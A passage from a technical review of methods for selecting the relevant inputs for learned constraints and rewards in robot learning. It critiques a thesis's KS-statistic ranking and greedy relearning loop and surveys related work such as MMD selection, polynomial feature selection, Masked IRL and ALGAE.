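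That inference fails for inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose a driving rule requires staying three seconds behind the car in front. The expert and the nominal driver could have the same distribution of speeds and the same distribution of following distances, but the expert leaves more distance at higher speeds, while the nominal driver's distance is unrelated to speed. The KS statistic would then be close to 0 for both speed and distance, although the rule depends on both.

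A large difference also doesn't show that the constraint depends on an input, because the difference can be a side effect of obeying the rule. On the running robot, the expert moves forwards from the start and the nominal agent moves backwards, so the cut that best separates their positions is near z = 0 rather than at the limit of −1. The statistic should be close to 1 for z, but also for forward speed. Their ranking may depend on details of the gait, such as how often the speed briefly changes sign within a stride.

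### Ranking the inputs once

Gaurav describes two algorithms built on these scores. The simpler one never learns a constraint:

1. Train a policy on the known reward with no constraint, and record its behaviour as nominal data.
2. Label the expert and nominal state-action pairs.
3. Select the next input, by the KS statistic or by one of the baselines.
4. Repeat step 3 until a stopping rule applies.

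An input's KS statistic does not depend on the inputs already selected, so with this method step 3 takes inputs in order from a single sorted list. The procedure requires training a policy once, and it can run before the designer makes any decisions about the constraint function.

### The greedy loop

The aim is to find a set of inputs from which inverse constraint learning (ICL) can recover the expert's behaviour. In principle, one could learn a constraint from every possible set, train a policy under each constraint, and keep the set whose policy behaves most like the expert. For the running robot's 24 inputs, this would take almost 17 million runs of ICL. An ordinary greedy search, which tries every remaining input before adding the best one, would still need 300 runs to rank all 24.

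Gaurav's second algorithm is also greedy, but it uses the KS statistic to decide which input to add and so needs only one run of ICL per addition:

1. Train a policy without a constraint and record nominal data, as before.
2. Add the input that differs most between the expert data and the current nominal data.
3. Run ICL with only the selected inputs.
4. Train a policy under the resulting constraint, record new nominal data from it, and return to step 2.

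The first input chosen is the same as in the single ranking. After that, new nominal data come from an agent that already obeys a constraint on the selected inputs, so the statistic measures what the expert still does differently.

The loop should therefore pass over redundant inputs. Suppose the data contain the position x and an exact copy x′. The single ranking places them next to each other because their statistics are identical. In the loop, selecting x leads to a policy that visits roughly the same positions as the expert. The policy then also matches the expert on x′, so the statistic for x′ falls and any input that still differs ranks above it. When Gaurav added such a copy to the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the loop selected it later than the single ranking did in four of five runs.

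The same mechanism can exclude inputs that differ only as a side effect, if the relevant input is added first. If the loop starts with the running robot's position, the next policy stops running backwards, so its forward speed becomes similar to the expert's and ranks lower on the list. If the loop starts with speed, however, a constraint on backward movement also makes the robot run forwards, and its position no longer differs from the expert's. The loop never discards an input, so it could finish with speed but not position. The resulting constraint would reproduce the expert's behaviour on the original task but forbid permitted backward runs.

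This requires step 3 to succeed. If ICL learns a poor constraint from x, the next policy will still differ from the expert in x, and therefore in x′, so the loop may add the copy.

### The cost of relearning the constraint

Each pass through step 3 is a complete run of the constraint-learning loop, which itself trains a new policy in every round. In the thesis's main experiments on the two simulated robots, Gaurav used five rounds per run and 200,000 simulation steps per policy. Step 4 adds one more training. If the selection loop uses the same settings, the totals are:

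| Task | Selection method | Policy trainings | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 24 inputs | Single ranking | 1 | 0.2 million |
| HalfCheetah, 24 inputs | Greedy loop, all inputs | 139 | 28 million |
| Ant, 121 inputs | Single ranking | 1 | 0.2 million |
| Ant, 121 inputs | Greedy loop, all inputs | 721 | 144 million |

These are upper limits, because Gaurav and colleagues' algorithm can end a run early if the agent's behaviour is close enough to the expert's. Skipping step 4 and using the last policy from the ICL run would save about a sixth of the work. But the algorithm adjusts the constraint once more after training its last policy, so that policy would not have been trained under the final constraint.

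Stopping after a few inputs helps much more. Selecting six inputs takes at most 31 policy trainings, whatever the total number of inputs. Computing the KS statistics adds negligible work by comparison.

Gaurav lists the amount of computation the method needs among its limitations, and it also restricted his experiments. He ran most of the selection tasks with a single random seed. He used five seeds for the two robots, but ended each run of the loop as soon as it selected z. Only someone who already knows the relevant input can save time this way.

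### When to stop

The thesis words the stopping rule differently for the two algorithms. The single ranking stops when the selected input's p-value "drops below 0.01", but the greedy loop stops when it rises above 0.01, meaning the difference is no longer statistically significant.

These rules are opposites, and only the second makes sense. Suppose the selected inputs have p-values of 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.03, in that order. Under the rule for the single ranking, the algorithm would stop after the first input because that input differs so clearly. If no input differed significantly, the algorithm would never meet the stopping condition and would select them all. The wording of this rule is probably a mistake. It does not affect the thesis's results for the single ranking, which are rankings, not sets chosen by the rule.

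Even the sensible rule includes one input too many, because Gaurav's pseudocode for both algorithms adds the selected input to the set before checking whether to stop. With the p-values above, the loop would return all three inputs, including the one whose insignificant difference ended the search. If the check came first, the loop would return only the first two.

False alarms are also more likely than the 0.01 level suggests, because each round tests the remaining input with the largest difference. If 23 irrelevant inputs varied independently and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 21%. With Ant's 120 irrelevant inputs, it would be 70%. The usual correction is to divide 0.01 by the number of remaining inputs.

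Even with a perfect test, the loop could keep adding inputs that have nothing to do with the rule. The expert and the nominal agent in each round are trained separately, and two training runs rarely produce exactly the same gait. Their joint angles can therefore differ even when the loop has found the right inputs and the right constraint, and a significance test would correctly detect this difference. A better baseline would be how much the inputs differ among several policies trained under the same constraint. The loop could then stop once the expert differed from the agent no more than those policies differed from one another.

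## How accurately the comparison finds the right inputs

Gaurav tested the KS comparison on six tasks with between 3 and 121 inputs. He listed the relevant inputs for each task by hand and counted a ranking as correct if it placed all of them above every irrelevant input. He had set the rule himself in the four simulated tasks, so he knew which inputs it used. Nobody knows the drivers' rule in the two highway tasks, so he relied on his own judgement of what matters when one car follows another.

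### Three small tasks

In the smallest task, an agent crosses a 7-by-7 grid under a rule that depends on its coordinates x and y but not on its next move. The single ranking and the greedy loop, which relearns the constraint after each addition, both ranked the move last. Three of the four baselines did too, and the fourth, MRMR, ranked it second. The task of balancing a pole on a cart has five inputs, and its rule depends only on the cart's position. All six methods ranked that position first.

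The simplified highway task is the only one where the KS statistic's results differ from those of every baseline. Gaurav lists the gap to the car in front, the speed and the acceleration as relevant inputs, and the car's x and y coordinates as irrelevant.

| Method | Order of selection | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| CIFE | y, gap, acceleration, speed, x | No |
| DISR | y, acceleration, speed, x, gap | No |
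| CMIM | acceleration, y, gap, speed, x | No |
| MRMR | acceleration, speed, x, gap, y | No |
| KS, single ranking | speed, acceleration, gap, y, x | Yes |
| KS, greedy loop | speed, acceleration, gap, x, y | Yes |

A random ranking would be correct with probability 1/3 on the grid, 1/5 on the cart and 1/10 on the highway, so a method would get all three right by luck only once in 150 attempts. The KS statistic clearly ranks inputs better than chance, but the evidence that it beats the baselines is much weaker. Only 5 of the baselines' 12 rankings contain a mistake, and 4 of those 5 are on the highway, although Gaurav writes that the baselines fail on these simple tasks. He also ran each task with only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

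The highway result depends on counting acceleration as relevant. When Gaurav and colleagues learned a constraint for car-following, they gave it only speed and gap. If only those two inputs were relevant, all six methods would fail, because both KS rankings would also be wrong in placing acceleration above gap.

### The full highway task

The full version has 16 inputs, of which Gaurav lists five as relevant: the gap, a processed version of the gap, the speed and two acceleration values. The single ranking put these five in the first five places. A random order would have a 1 in 4,368 chance of doing so.

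The greedy loop did worse despite needing far more computation. It chose, in order, the gap, an acceleration value, the y coordinate, the speed, the x coordinate, the processed gap and the other acceleration value, so all five relevant inputs were among the first seven. Gaurav notes that his learned policies for this task did not match the drivers very closely, and the remaining differences may have made the coordinates rank higher.

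Adding the processed gap late may be correct, because this input largely repeats what the gap already contains, and the loop is designed to postpone redundant inputs.

### One input among 24 or 121

The two simulated robots are a harder test, because only the position z matters. Gaurav used five seeds for each robot and recorded when each method selected z:

| Robot | Method | Place of z in five runs | Median | Mean |
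|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 24 inputs | Single ranking | 1, 1, 1, 3, 11 | 1 | 3.4 |
| HalfCheetah, 24 inputs | Greedy loop | 1, 1, 1, 2, 7 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Ant, 121 inputs | Single ranking | 3, 5, 6, 15, 21 | 6 | 10 |
| Ant, 121 inputs | Greedy loop | 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 6 | 6 |

Both methods do far better than a random order, which would rank z 12.5th on average for HalfCheetah and 61st for Ant. Neither method ever ranked z first on Ant, and Gaurav attributes this to the number of inputs.

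He attributes the lower means to relearning. On Ant, z ranked 7th in the loop's worst run and 21st in the single ranking's, but the loop's best run ranked it 5th and the single ranking's best ranked it 3rd. If we divided the ten Ant results at random into two groups of five, the means would differ by 4 or more in 42% of cases, so the improvement could easily be chance. The benefit to a designer depends on how many inputs they keep. If they keep the first six, either method includes z in three of the five Ant runs. If they keep seven, the single ranking still includes it in three runs, while the loop includes it in all five.

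### A duplicated input

Gaurav tested how the loop handles redundant inputs by adding an exact copy of the cart's position x to the pole task, making six inputs in total.

| Seed | Single ranking: x, copy | Greedy loop: x, copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |

Relearning separated the copy from the original, moving the copy's median place from 2 to 4, which Gaurav takes as confirmation. But if relearning worked perfectly, the copy would come last, and it never did. In the four runs where the loop selected x first, the copy's average place was 3.5, while a random order of the five remaining inputs would give an average of 4.

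With seed 2, the copy came right after x, so the policy trained under a constraint on x must still have differed from the expert more in x than in any other input. The problem was more serious with seed 1, where another input came first and relearning then moved x from second place to fourth. Constraining the wrong input had apparently brought the agent's position closer to the expert's, which made the relevant input, x, look less important.

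### The final subsets

In a further experiment, Gaurav let the loop stop by itself when the selected input's p-value rose above 0.01:

| Task | Inputs kept | Relevant inputs kept | Irrelevant inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Pole on a cart | 2 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Simplified highway | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Full highway | 7 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
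| HalfCheetah | 6 of 24 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 23 |
| Ant | 4 of 121 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 120 |

The loop kept every relevant input, which Gaurav considers the main goal, and he accepts that it also keeps some irrelevant ones. It removed no inputs on the simplified highway. On HalfCheetah, five of the six inputs it kept are irrelevant. If the inputs follow the simulator's usual order, these five are the body's height and tilt, two joint angles and a motor command. They do not include forward speed, as we would expect if a constraint on z had already stopped the robot from running backwards. The two policies were trained separately, and the remaining difference between them looks like a difference in gait.

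The perfect record on relevant inputs is partly due to the extra input that the loop adds before it stops. The last input in a shortened list should be the one whose difference was not significant. That input is relevant on the grid, the full highway and Ant (where it is z). If the loop had checked significance before adding each input, it would have returned only three irrelevant inputs for Ant, unless Gaurav ended that run by hand when z appeared, as he did in the five-seed runs. Checking first would have helped on the cart and HalfCheetah, where the last input was irrelevant.

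These results also come from single runs, and the order in which the loop chooses inputs varies between runs. On the pole task, the loop's second choice was the pole's angle in the ranking experiment and the pole's rotational speed in this one.

### Rules that depend on two inputs together

None of the six tasks includes a rule that the KS statistic would be certain to miss. Suppose a rule forbids states in which x and y have the same sign. The nominal agent visits all four combinations of signs equally often, and the expert divides its time between the two permitted ones:

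| Sign of x | Sign of y | Permitted? | Expert's share | Nominal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| + | − | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| − | + | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| − | − | No | 0 | 0.25 |

In both data sets, x and y are each positive half the time. If the size of each also has the same distribution in both sets, the KS statistic for each input differs from 0 only by chance, however much data we collect. The single ranking would place both inputs among the irrelevant ones. The loop would add whichever input differed most by chance, then stop because the difference was insignificant.

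*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) scores candidate inputs for a reward one at a time and acknowledges that this test ignores interactions between them. It argues that the later reward learning will take those interactions into account. But reward learning can do this only for inputs that have been selected, and in the example neither x nor y would be.

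A joint comparison can find such pairs. Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison*, use a distance based on a similarity score k between two states:

MMD² = E[k(expert, expert′)] + E[k(nominal, nominal′)] − 2·E[k(expert, nominal)].

Let k be 1 if two states agree in the signs of all the inputs being compared, and 0 otherwise. With x alone, two randomly drawn states agree half the time whichever data sets they come from, so MMD² = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. With x and y together, two expert states agree half the time, two nominal states agree a quarter of the time, and an expert state and a nominal state agree a quarter of the time. MMD² is then 0.5 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, so the two data sets can be told apart.

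Mitsuzawa and colleagues choose the inputs by giving each one a weight inside a smoother similarity score. They adjust the weights on half the data to make the two samples as easy to distinguish as possible, with a penalty that shrinks unhelpful weights to zero. They then check the selected inputs with a permutation test on the other half. A second version averages over ten such splits and several penalty strengths. They tested both versions on artificial data with 200 examples per sample and 20 variables, 2 of which differed between the samples. One setting resembled the same-sign rule, because those two variables were identical in one sample and independent in the other. Across the six settings, the averaging version usually did about as well as a version whose penalty they had tuned using the correct answer.

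Their definition of a variable worth keeping is less helpful for a robot. A variable is redundant only if it belongs to a group that has the same distribution in both samples and is independent of all the other variables. A running robot's joints move together, so perhaps no group of its inputs is independent of the rest, and all 24 inputs would then count as worth keeping.

*Variable Selection for Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Dey and Xie, 2023) instead fixes the number of variables and searches for the subset of that size that best separates the samples. The amount of data this method needs depends mainly on how many variables it selects, not on how many there are, so it would suit Ant. But the designer has to guess how many inputs the rule uses.

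### Side effects of obeying the rule

A joint test would be just as likely to select forward speed on the running robot, because the expert and the nominal agent really do differ in it. Whether that is an error depends on what constraint learning can recover in the first place. Suppose the robot is moving backwards at speed v and can brake at a rate of at most b. It needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so it can no longer obey the rule z ≥ −1 once

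z < −1 + v²/(2b).

With v = 2 and b = 4, the point of no return is z = −0.5. A careful expert never moves backwards at that speed when z is below −0.5, although the rule allows those positions.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) defines the backward reachable tube as the set of states from which a violation is inevitable. It proves that avoiding the forbidden states and avoiding the whole tube have the same best policies, so safe demonstrations alone cannot distinguish the two constraints. It also proves that a single round of idealised constraint learning recovers exactly the tube, provided the expert sometimes visits every state outside it. The best classifier scores each state by the logarithm of how often the nominal agent visits it relative to the expert. This score is infinite throughout the tube because the expert never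 goes there.

The test used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The rule depended only on the car's two coordinates, but the state also included its heading, which determines whether the car is about to hit the obstacle. The constraint learned from about 200 demonstrations came close to the separately computed tube. The learned constraint was larger for a car that steered and changed speed less sharply.

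Heading is therefore irrelevant to the rule but relevant to the constraint that the demonstrations support. Selecting it would count as a mistake under Gaurav's hand-made lists. Keeping heading does no harm for the same car and may help the policy act early to avoid a violation, but the learned constraint would forbid safe states for a more agile car. The pole's angle may be a similar case in the pole task, since an agent has to lean the pole to move the cart out of the forbidden region, and both KS rankings put the angle second.

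Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. In the braking example, a second robot with b = 40 would have its point of no return at −0.95 instead of −0.5, so the combined constraint would lie much closer to the true limit. This method has to combine the learned constraints, not the lists of inputs. Speed would appear on both robots' lists because it would differ between expert and nominal data for each robot, and each constraint needs speed as an input to represent its own tube.

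### Dependent steps and repeated tests

Treating every step as an independent value sets the KS threshold far too low. For Ant, Gaurav used data sets of 50 trajectories, each 500 steps long. This gives 25,000 steps on each side of the comparison and a threshold of 0.015, so the loop should have kept adding inputs for a long time.

Yet the loop stopped after selecting four inputs. Because it always picks the input with the largest remaining difference, stopping there would mean that the agent matched the expert to within 0.015 on z and on all 117 inputs left out. That is hard to believe given the NAD scores. NAD along z is the area between the two cumulative curves, so with such a close match it could be at most 0.15 on a grid 10 units long. The policies trained with z alone scored 2.49 on average, and even if the scores count bins of 0.1, that is 0.25 units, which is above the limit. The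 test may have used far fewer values than the description implies, or Gaurav may have ended the run by hand. He lists the selected inputs without their KS statistics or p-values, so the reason for the early stop is unclear.

A designer can avoid the problem by counting independent observations instead of steps. If consecutive values of an input have correlation ρ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional step between values, n steps carry about as much information about the average as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent values. With ρ = 0.99, a run of 1,000 steps is equivalent to about 5 independent values, and 50 runs to about 250. The threshold is then roughly 0.15. A cruder method is to use one random step from each trajectory, which leaves 50 values per side and a threshold of 0.33. The position of a robot that runs the wrong way would still easily exceed that threshold.

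Testing many inputs at once matters less than dependence between steps. Dividing the significance level by Ant's 121 inputs raises the threshold by only 38%, for example from 0.33 to 0.45 with 50 values per side, while correcting for dependent steps can raise it more than tenfold. Neither correction removes real differences in gait.

### The missing comparison

Gaurav compared policies trained with z alone to policies trained with all inputs, but he does not report the same comparison for the subsets his method chose. The loop already included much of the computation needed for that comparison.

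The result is hard to predict. Reducing Ant's irrelevant inputs from 120 to 3 should make it much harder for the constraint function to separate the recordings by adding up many small accidental differences. But the method removes the inputs that differ least between expert and nominal data, and a classifier would have given most of those little weight anyway. The irrelevant inputs that remain are the ones that differ most, so the constraint function is most likely to rely on them.

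It would be useful to train constraints on HalfCheetah with four sets of inputs: z alone, the six selected inputs, z plus five randomly chosen inputs, and all 24. Comparing the second and third would show whether the selected inputs are more harmful than random ones. Testing each constraint on states that combine a forbidden position with forward speed would also show whether it depends on speed.

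Gaurav concedes that his method's performance is hard to assess when nobody knows the relevant inputs, especially in large input spaces, and he leaves better accuracy on the two robots to future work. One partial check for real tasks is to add inputs that are irrelevant by construction, such as joint angles from another trajectory chosen at random, and count how often the method selects them. This would measure how often the method selects inputs by chance, but not how often it selects side effects. Running more seeds would also help, and other researchers can do so because Gaurav has published his code.

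## Selecting a reward's inputs from candidate features and from instructions

Gaurav's KS comparison needs nominal data from an agent trained on the known reward. In IRL the reward is unknown, so nobody can train such an agent. Researchers have instead chosen inputs using statistics of the demonstrations and people's knowledge of the task, often expressed as an instruction that a language model interprets.

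### Candidates built from the state

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ_Kφ_K(s),

where a feature φ is any number computed from the state. The raw state variables alone are often not enough. A pendulum that should stand still needs a penalty for turning in either direction, but a weight on its speed penalises one direction and rewards the other. The square of the speed avoids this. The list of candidates therefore contains every state variable and every product of two, including squares. A state of d variables gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, which is 14 for d = 4 and 170 for d = 17.

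The products also have a statistical justification. Maximum-entropy IRL adjusts the weights until the learned policy's average of each feature equals the expert's. The covariance of two state variables is

cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = E[sᵢsⱼ] − E[sᵢ]E[sⱼ],

and every average on the right is the average of a candidate. A policy that matches the expert on all the candidates therefore has the same means and covariances, which are the first two moments of the state distribution. This covers the same-sign rule, which the KS statistic misses. If x and y are always 1 or −1, each averages 0 in both data sets, but the product xy averages −1 for the expert and 0 for the nominal agent.

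The first two moments do not determine the whole distribution. For example, a variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve. A follow-up by Baimukashev and three co-authors, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, added products of three variables so that the features also capture skewness. For d = 17, this raises the number of candidates to 1,139.

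### Ranking the candidates by trajectory probability

Matching over a thousand averages from a limited set of demonstrations would mean matching many accidents. Baimukashev and colleagues therefore keep only a few candidates, but they have no true rewards to select them by. They take substitute labels from the maximum-entropy model, in which

log P(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + θ_Kφ_K(τ) − log Z.

Here φᵢ(τ) is the sum of feature i along trajectory τ, and Z is the same for every trajectory. Features that belong in the reward should therefore help predict how probable a trajectory is. The method has five steps:

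1. Estimate how densely the expert's states cluster around each point, by placing a small bell curve on every recorded state and averaging the curves.
2. Multiply these densities along each trajectory to estimate its probability, and take the logarithm.
3. For each candidate, calculate the correlation r between its sums and the log-probabilities over all n trajectories.
4. Rank the candidates by the F-statistic, F = r²(n − 2)/(1 − r²), and keep the highest.
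5. Fit the weights of those kept. Train a policy on the current reward, change each weight in proportion to the expert's average minus the policy's, and repeat.

Since n is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on the size of r. Computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and the ranking requires no policy training. Step 2 wrongly treats successive states as independent, so the follow-up instead uses the probability of each state given the previous one.

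A more serious weakness is that, in the formula for log P(τ), every difference in probability comes from the reward. Suppose the expert's state variables are independent standard normal variables. The log density is then a constant minus (s₁² + … + s_d²)/2, and every square has the same correlation with it, −1/√d. The ranking therefore does not distinguish a joint that the expert deliberately holds near the middle of its range from one that a spring keeps there. Gaurav's comparison would not select the second joint, because the spring acts on the nominal agent too.

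The fitting step might not remove it either. If the spring keeps the policy's average close to the expert's regardless of the weight, the weight stays near its starting value, which the algorithm draws at random between −1 and 1.

The follow-up adds trajectories from a policy trained for only 40,000 steps to provide some contrast, and labels them with random values from the lowest tenth of the expert's log-probabilities. This should favour features that differ between good and poor behaviour, but those include side effects of good behaviour.

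### Results on seven simulated tasks

Baimukashev and colleagues first tested the method on three small tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a set height. Trained policies served as the experts and supplied 200 trajectories for the pendulum, 200 for the pole and 100 for the arm. The table gives the average true reward over ten test runs.

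| Features in the learned reward | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random choice of candidates | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Chosen by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected candidates | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The selected features came close to the best result in every task, while hand-picked features worked only for the pendulum, even after several attempts to improve them. But the cart was the only task where the selected features clearly beat using all the candidates. For the other two tasks, Baimukashev and colleagues report that the selected features produced state distributions considerably closer to the expert's. They suggest that noise or spurious correlations explain the difference, but they did not test this directly.

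These experiments do not show whether the method selected the right inputs. The true reward for the cart is 1 for every step the pole stays up, and for the arm it is −1 for every step before it reaches the target. Neither reward provides a list of relevant inputs to check the selection against.

The follow-up used four simulated running and hopping robots, with 100 to 150 expert trajectories each. The scores are again true rewards, averaged over ten test runs:

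| Robot | State variables | State variables only | Chosen by hand | Selected candidates | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 27 | 1,681 ± 1,000 | 1,095 ± 552 | 2,236 ± 987 | 1,970 ± 938 |
| Hopper | 11 | 1,222 ± 606 | 975 ± 382 | 2,110 ± 198 | 2,901 ± 16 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,157 ± 383 | 1,233 ± 209 | 3,108 ± 296 | 4,242 ± 31 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 4,923 ± 904 | 4,991 ± 149 | 5,514 ± 204 | 6,806 ± 113 |

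Randomly chosen candidates did far worse on all four robots, scoring −213 on HalfCheetah for example, so the ranking carries useful information. But the comparison did not include a reward that uses all the candidates, so the improvement over plain state variables could come from the products as much as from the selection.

The selected rewards have between 10 and 20 weights, compared with 609 parameters in the neural networks of two rival methods, so a person can read them. The reward for HalfCheetah has 12 terms and begins

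R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − …)s₈ + …,

where s₈ is the forward speed, which the true reward also favours. Doubling the weight on speed made the robot faster on average and halving it made the robot slower.

The formula also contains doubtful dependences, because it uses 11 of the 17 state variables although the true reward depends only on forward movement and motor effort. The method scales each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If s₁₁ falls 2.8 standard deviations below its mean while the other variables in the bracket stay at theirs, the bracket reaches zero and running forwards earns no reward. The expert may rarely enter such states, but a policy in training could. The learned and true rewards had a correlation of 0.78 over 150 expert trajectories, but these trajectories give little information about states the expert avoids.

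Earlier methods for constructing features started from simple building blocks that the designer supplied. According to the follow-up's review, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) used regression trees to combine these blocks, alternating between adding features and refitting the reward. Choi and Kim (2013) used a Bayesian method to join them into logical conditions, such as "A and B". Levine and colleagues (2011) also used Gaussian processes to learn a nonlinear reward. With polynomials, the designer doesn't need to supply building blocks, but the state variables must still contain the relevant information.

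### Masks from an instruction

A person can say in one sentence that a robot should keep a mug away from a laptop, whereas inferring this from rankings would take many trajectories. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) pairs each demonstration with such a sentence. The robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table with a laptop on it, while a person stands nearby. The state has 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

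The language model GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of all 19 numbers, and returns a mask m, with mⱼ = 1 if number j matters for the instruction and 0 otherwise. For "Stay away from the laptop", the mask should keep the positions of the gripper and the laptop. The prompt includes some of the designers' knowledge, such as the advice to measure distance from a bulky object horizontally.

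The reward network still receives the whole state, together with a numerical encoding of the instruction ℓ, so one network can serve many preferences. Training adds a penalty to the usual IRL loss:

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|,

total loss = L_IRL + λ · L_mask.

The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is a copy of s with random noise between 0 and 1 added only to number j. The factor 1 − mⱼ removes the penalty for relevant numbers. For irrelevant numbers, the penalty trains the reward to be insensitive to the noise. The altered states don't have to be physically possible, which helps because they can change one input without changing others that always vary with it in the demonstrations.

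If the reward is linear, adding noise ε to input j changes it by wⱼε. Since ε averages 1/2, the penalty per state is λ/2 times the sum of |wⱼ| over the irrelevant inputs. In the earlier example, where nine irrelevant inputs always agree with the relevant one, ordinary training divided the weight equally among all ten inputs. Moving all the weight to the relevant input fits the data just as well and reduces the penalty to zero, so any positive λ favours the correct solution.

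Hwang and colleagues simulated people with preferences about five quantities: a mug's distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and whether the mug is upright. A simulated person can favour, oppose or ignore each quantity, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where all five are ignored. They trained on 40 preferences, then fine-tuned on 30 new ones. They measured how often the learned reward ranked two unseen trajectories in the same order as the true reward, with objects in new positions.

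Across five training runs, Masked IRL matched a version that used the instruction only as an input to the network, or beat it by up to 15%. Masked IRL generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference, while the version without masks needed up to 4.7 times as much data to perform comparably.

They also tested the method with 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a physical robot arm by hand. They used each learned reward to select the highest-scoring trajectory from a recorded set, then measured regret, which is how much less true reward that trajectory earned than the best one in the set. Average regret was 44.8% lower with the language model's masks than without masks, and 59.4% lower with masks based on the true preferences.

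Both tests use recorded trajectories, so they do not measure how much the mask helps when a policy trained on the reward behaves in ways outside those recordings, as Tien and colleagues' spinning arm did. The masking loss should help against that failure if the mask marks joint speed as irrelevant, but its noise covers only a limited range, and the arm's speed went far outside the recorded range.

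### Wrong masks and vague instructions

The simplest way to use a mask is to set every irrelevant number to zero before it reaches the network. This also beat the version without masks when the masks were perfect, but it did poorly with the language model's masks, especially when there were many demonstrations. The masking loss still gave stable gains with those masks. Hwang and colleagues explain that a mistaken mask can permanently hide a number the reward needs when that number is set to zero. Under the masking loss, the network can still use a wrongly masked number if ignoring it would fit the demonstrations badly enough.

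This protection depends on the demonstrations, so a wrong mask does the most harm when they provide the least evidence against it. If a relevant and an irrelevant input always vary together, and the mask swaps their labels, the penalty moves all the weight to the irrelevant one without worsening the fit. Ordinary training would at least have divided the weight between them.

People also give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away", which omits the object, or "Table", which omits whether to approach or avoid it. To fill in the missing part, Hwang and colleagues give another language model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, the model should return "Stay away from the table". If several readings fit, it returns them all.

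In a test with six preferences, each about one object, the clarified commands included the correct command 76.4% of the time. The table shows how clarification affected the masks. Precision is the share of inputs marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that the mask keeps.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
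| Vague, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

Clarifying the instructions removed many irrelevant inputs, while recall fell by only about one standard error. On new preferences, clarification improved every method's learned rewards, and Masked IRL with clarified instructions scored 21.4% higher than the maskless version with vague ones. These results are somewhat optimistic because Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, and a user who did not already have the correct commands could not identify that round.

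With clear instructions, the masks kept every relevant input, so deleting the other inputs should have done no harm. Deletion did poorly in an experiment that also included preferences about several quantities at once, and the masks may have been worse for those preferences.

### Features proposed by a language model

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, had earlier used a similar contrast to add features to a reward instead of masking inputs. Their method, ALGAE, combines IRL with a language model's background knowledge:

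1. Find the best trajectory under the current reward.
2. Show the language model this trajectory and the demonstration, and ask for one missing feature that explains the difference.
3. Have the model write code that computes the feature from the state.
4. Fit the weights by maximum-entropy IRL, and repeat until the best trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

Like Gaurav's greedy loop, this method compares the expert with an agent that follows the features found so far. Here, though, a language model picks the feature that explains how they differ, so it can choose "distance to the laptop" over an equally predictive joint angle. It can also define a quantity that the raw state lacks.

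Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated arm whose state had 97 numbers. In one test, the arm had to keep a mug from passing over a laptop that had moved since the demonstrations. ALGAE scored 0.93 on a scale from the worst trajectory to the best. A reward learned from the full state scored 0.38, the same as choosing trajectories at random. Prompting the language model for features without providing any trajectories, then fitting the features' weights, gave a score of 0.54, partly because many of the features were irrelevant.

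The advantage disappeared when the arm had to keep away from a person who had moved. ALGAE and a reward written entirely by the language model both scored 0.53. Peng and colleagues also decided when to stop by comparing trajectories on the true features, whereas a real user would have to rely on their own judgement. They acknowledge that the method works only if the language model's predictions match what the person wants.

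### Related methods that learn policies

Some robotics researchers apply the same ideas to imitation learning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues ask demonstrators to show which objects influenced their actions. People stick small markers on these objects or name them aloud while guiding the robot. The algorithm blacks out the rest of each camera image and trains a policy on what remains. It then trains a second network to extract the same information from complete images, so the trained robot needs neither markers nor speech.

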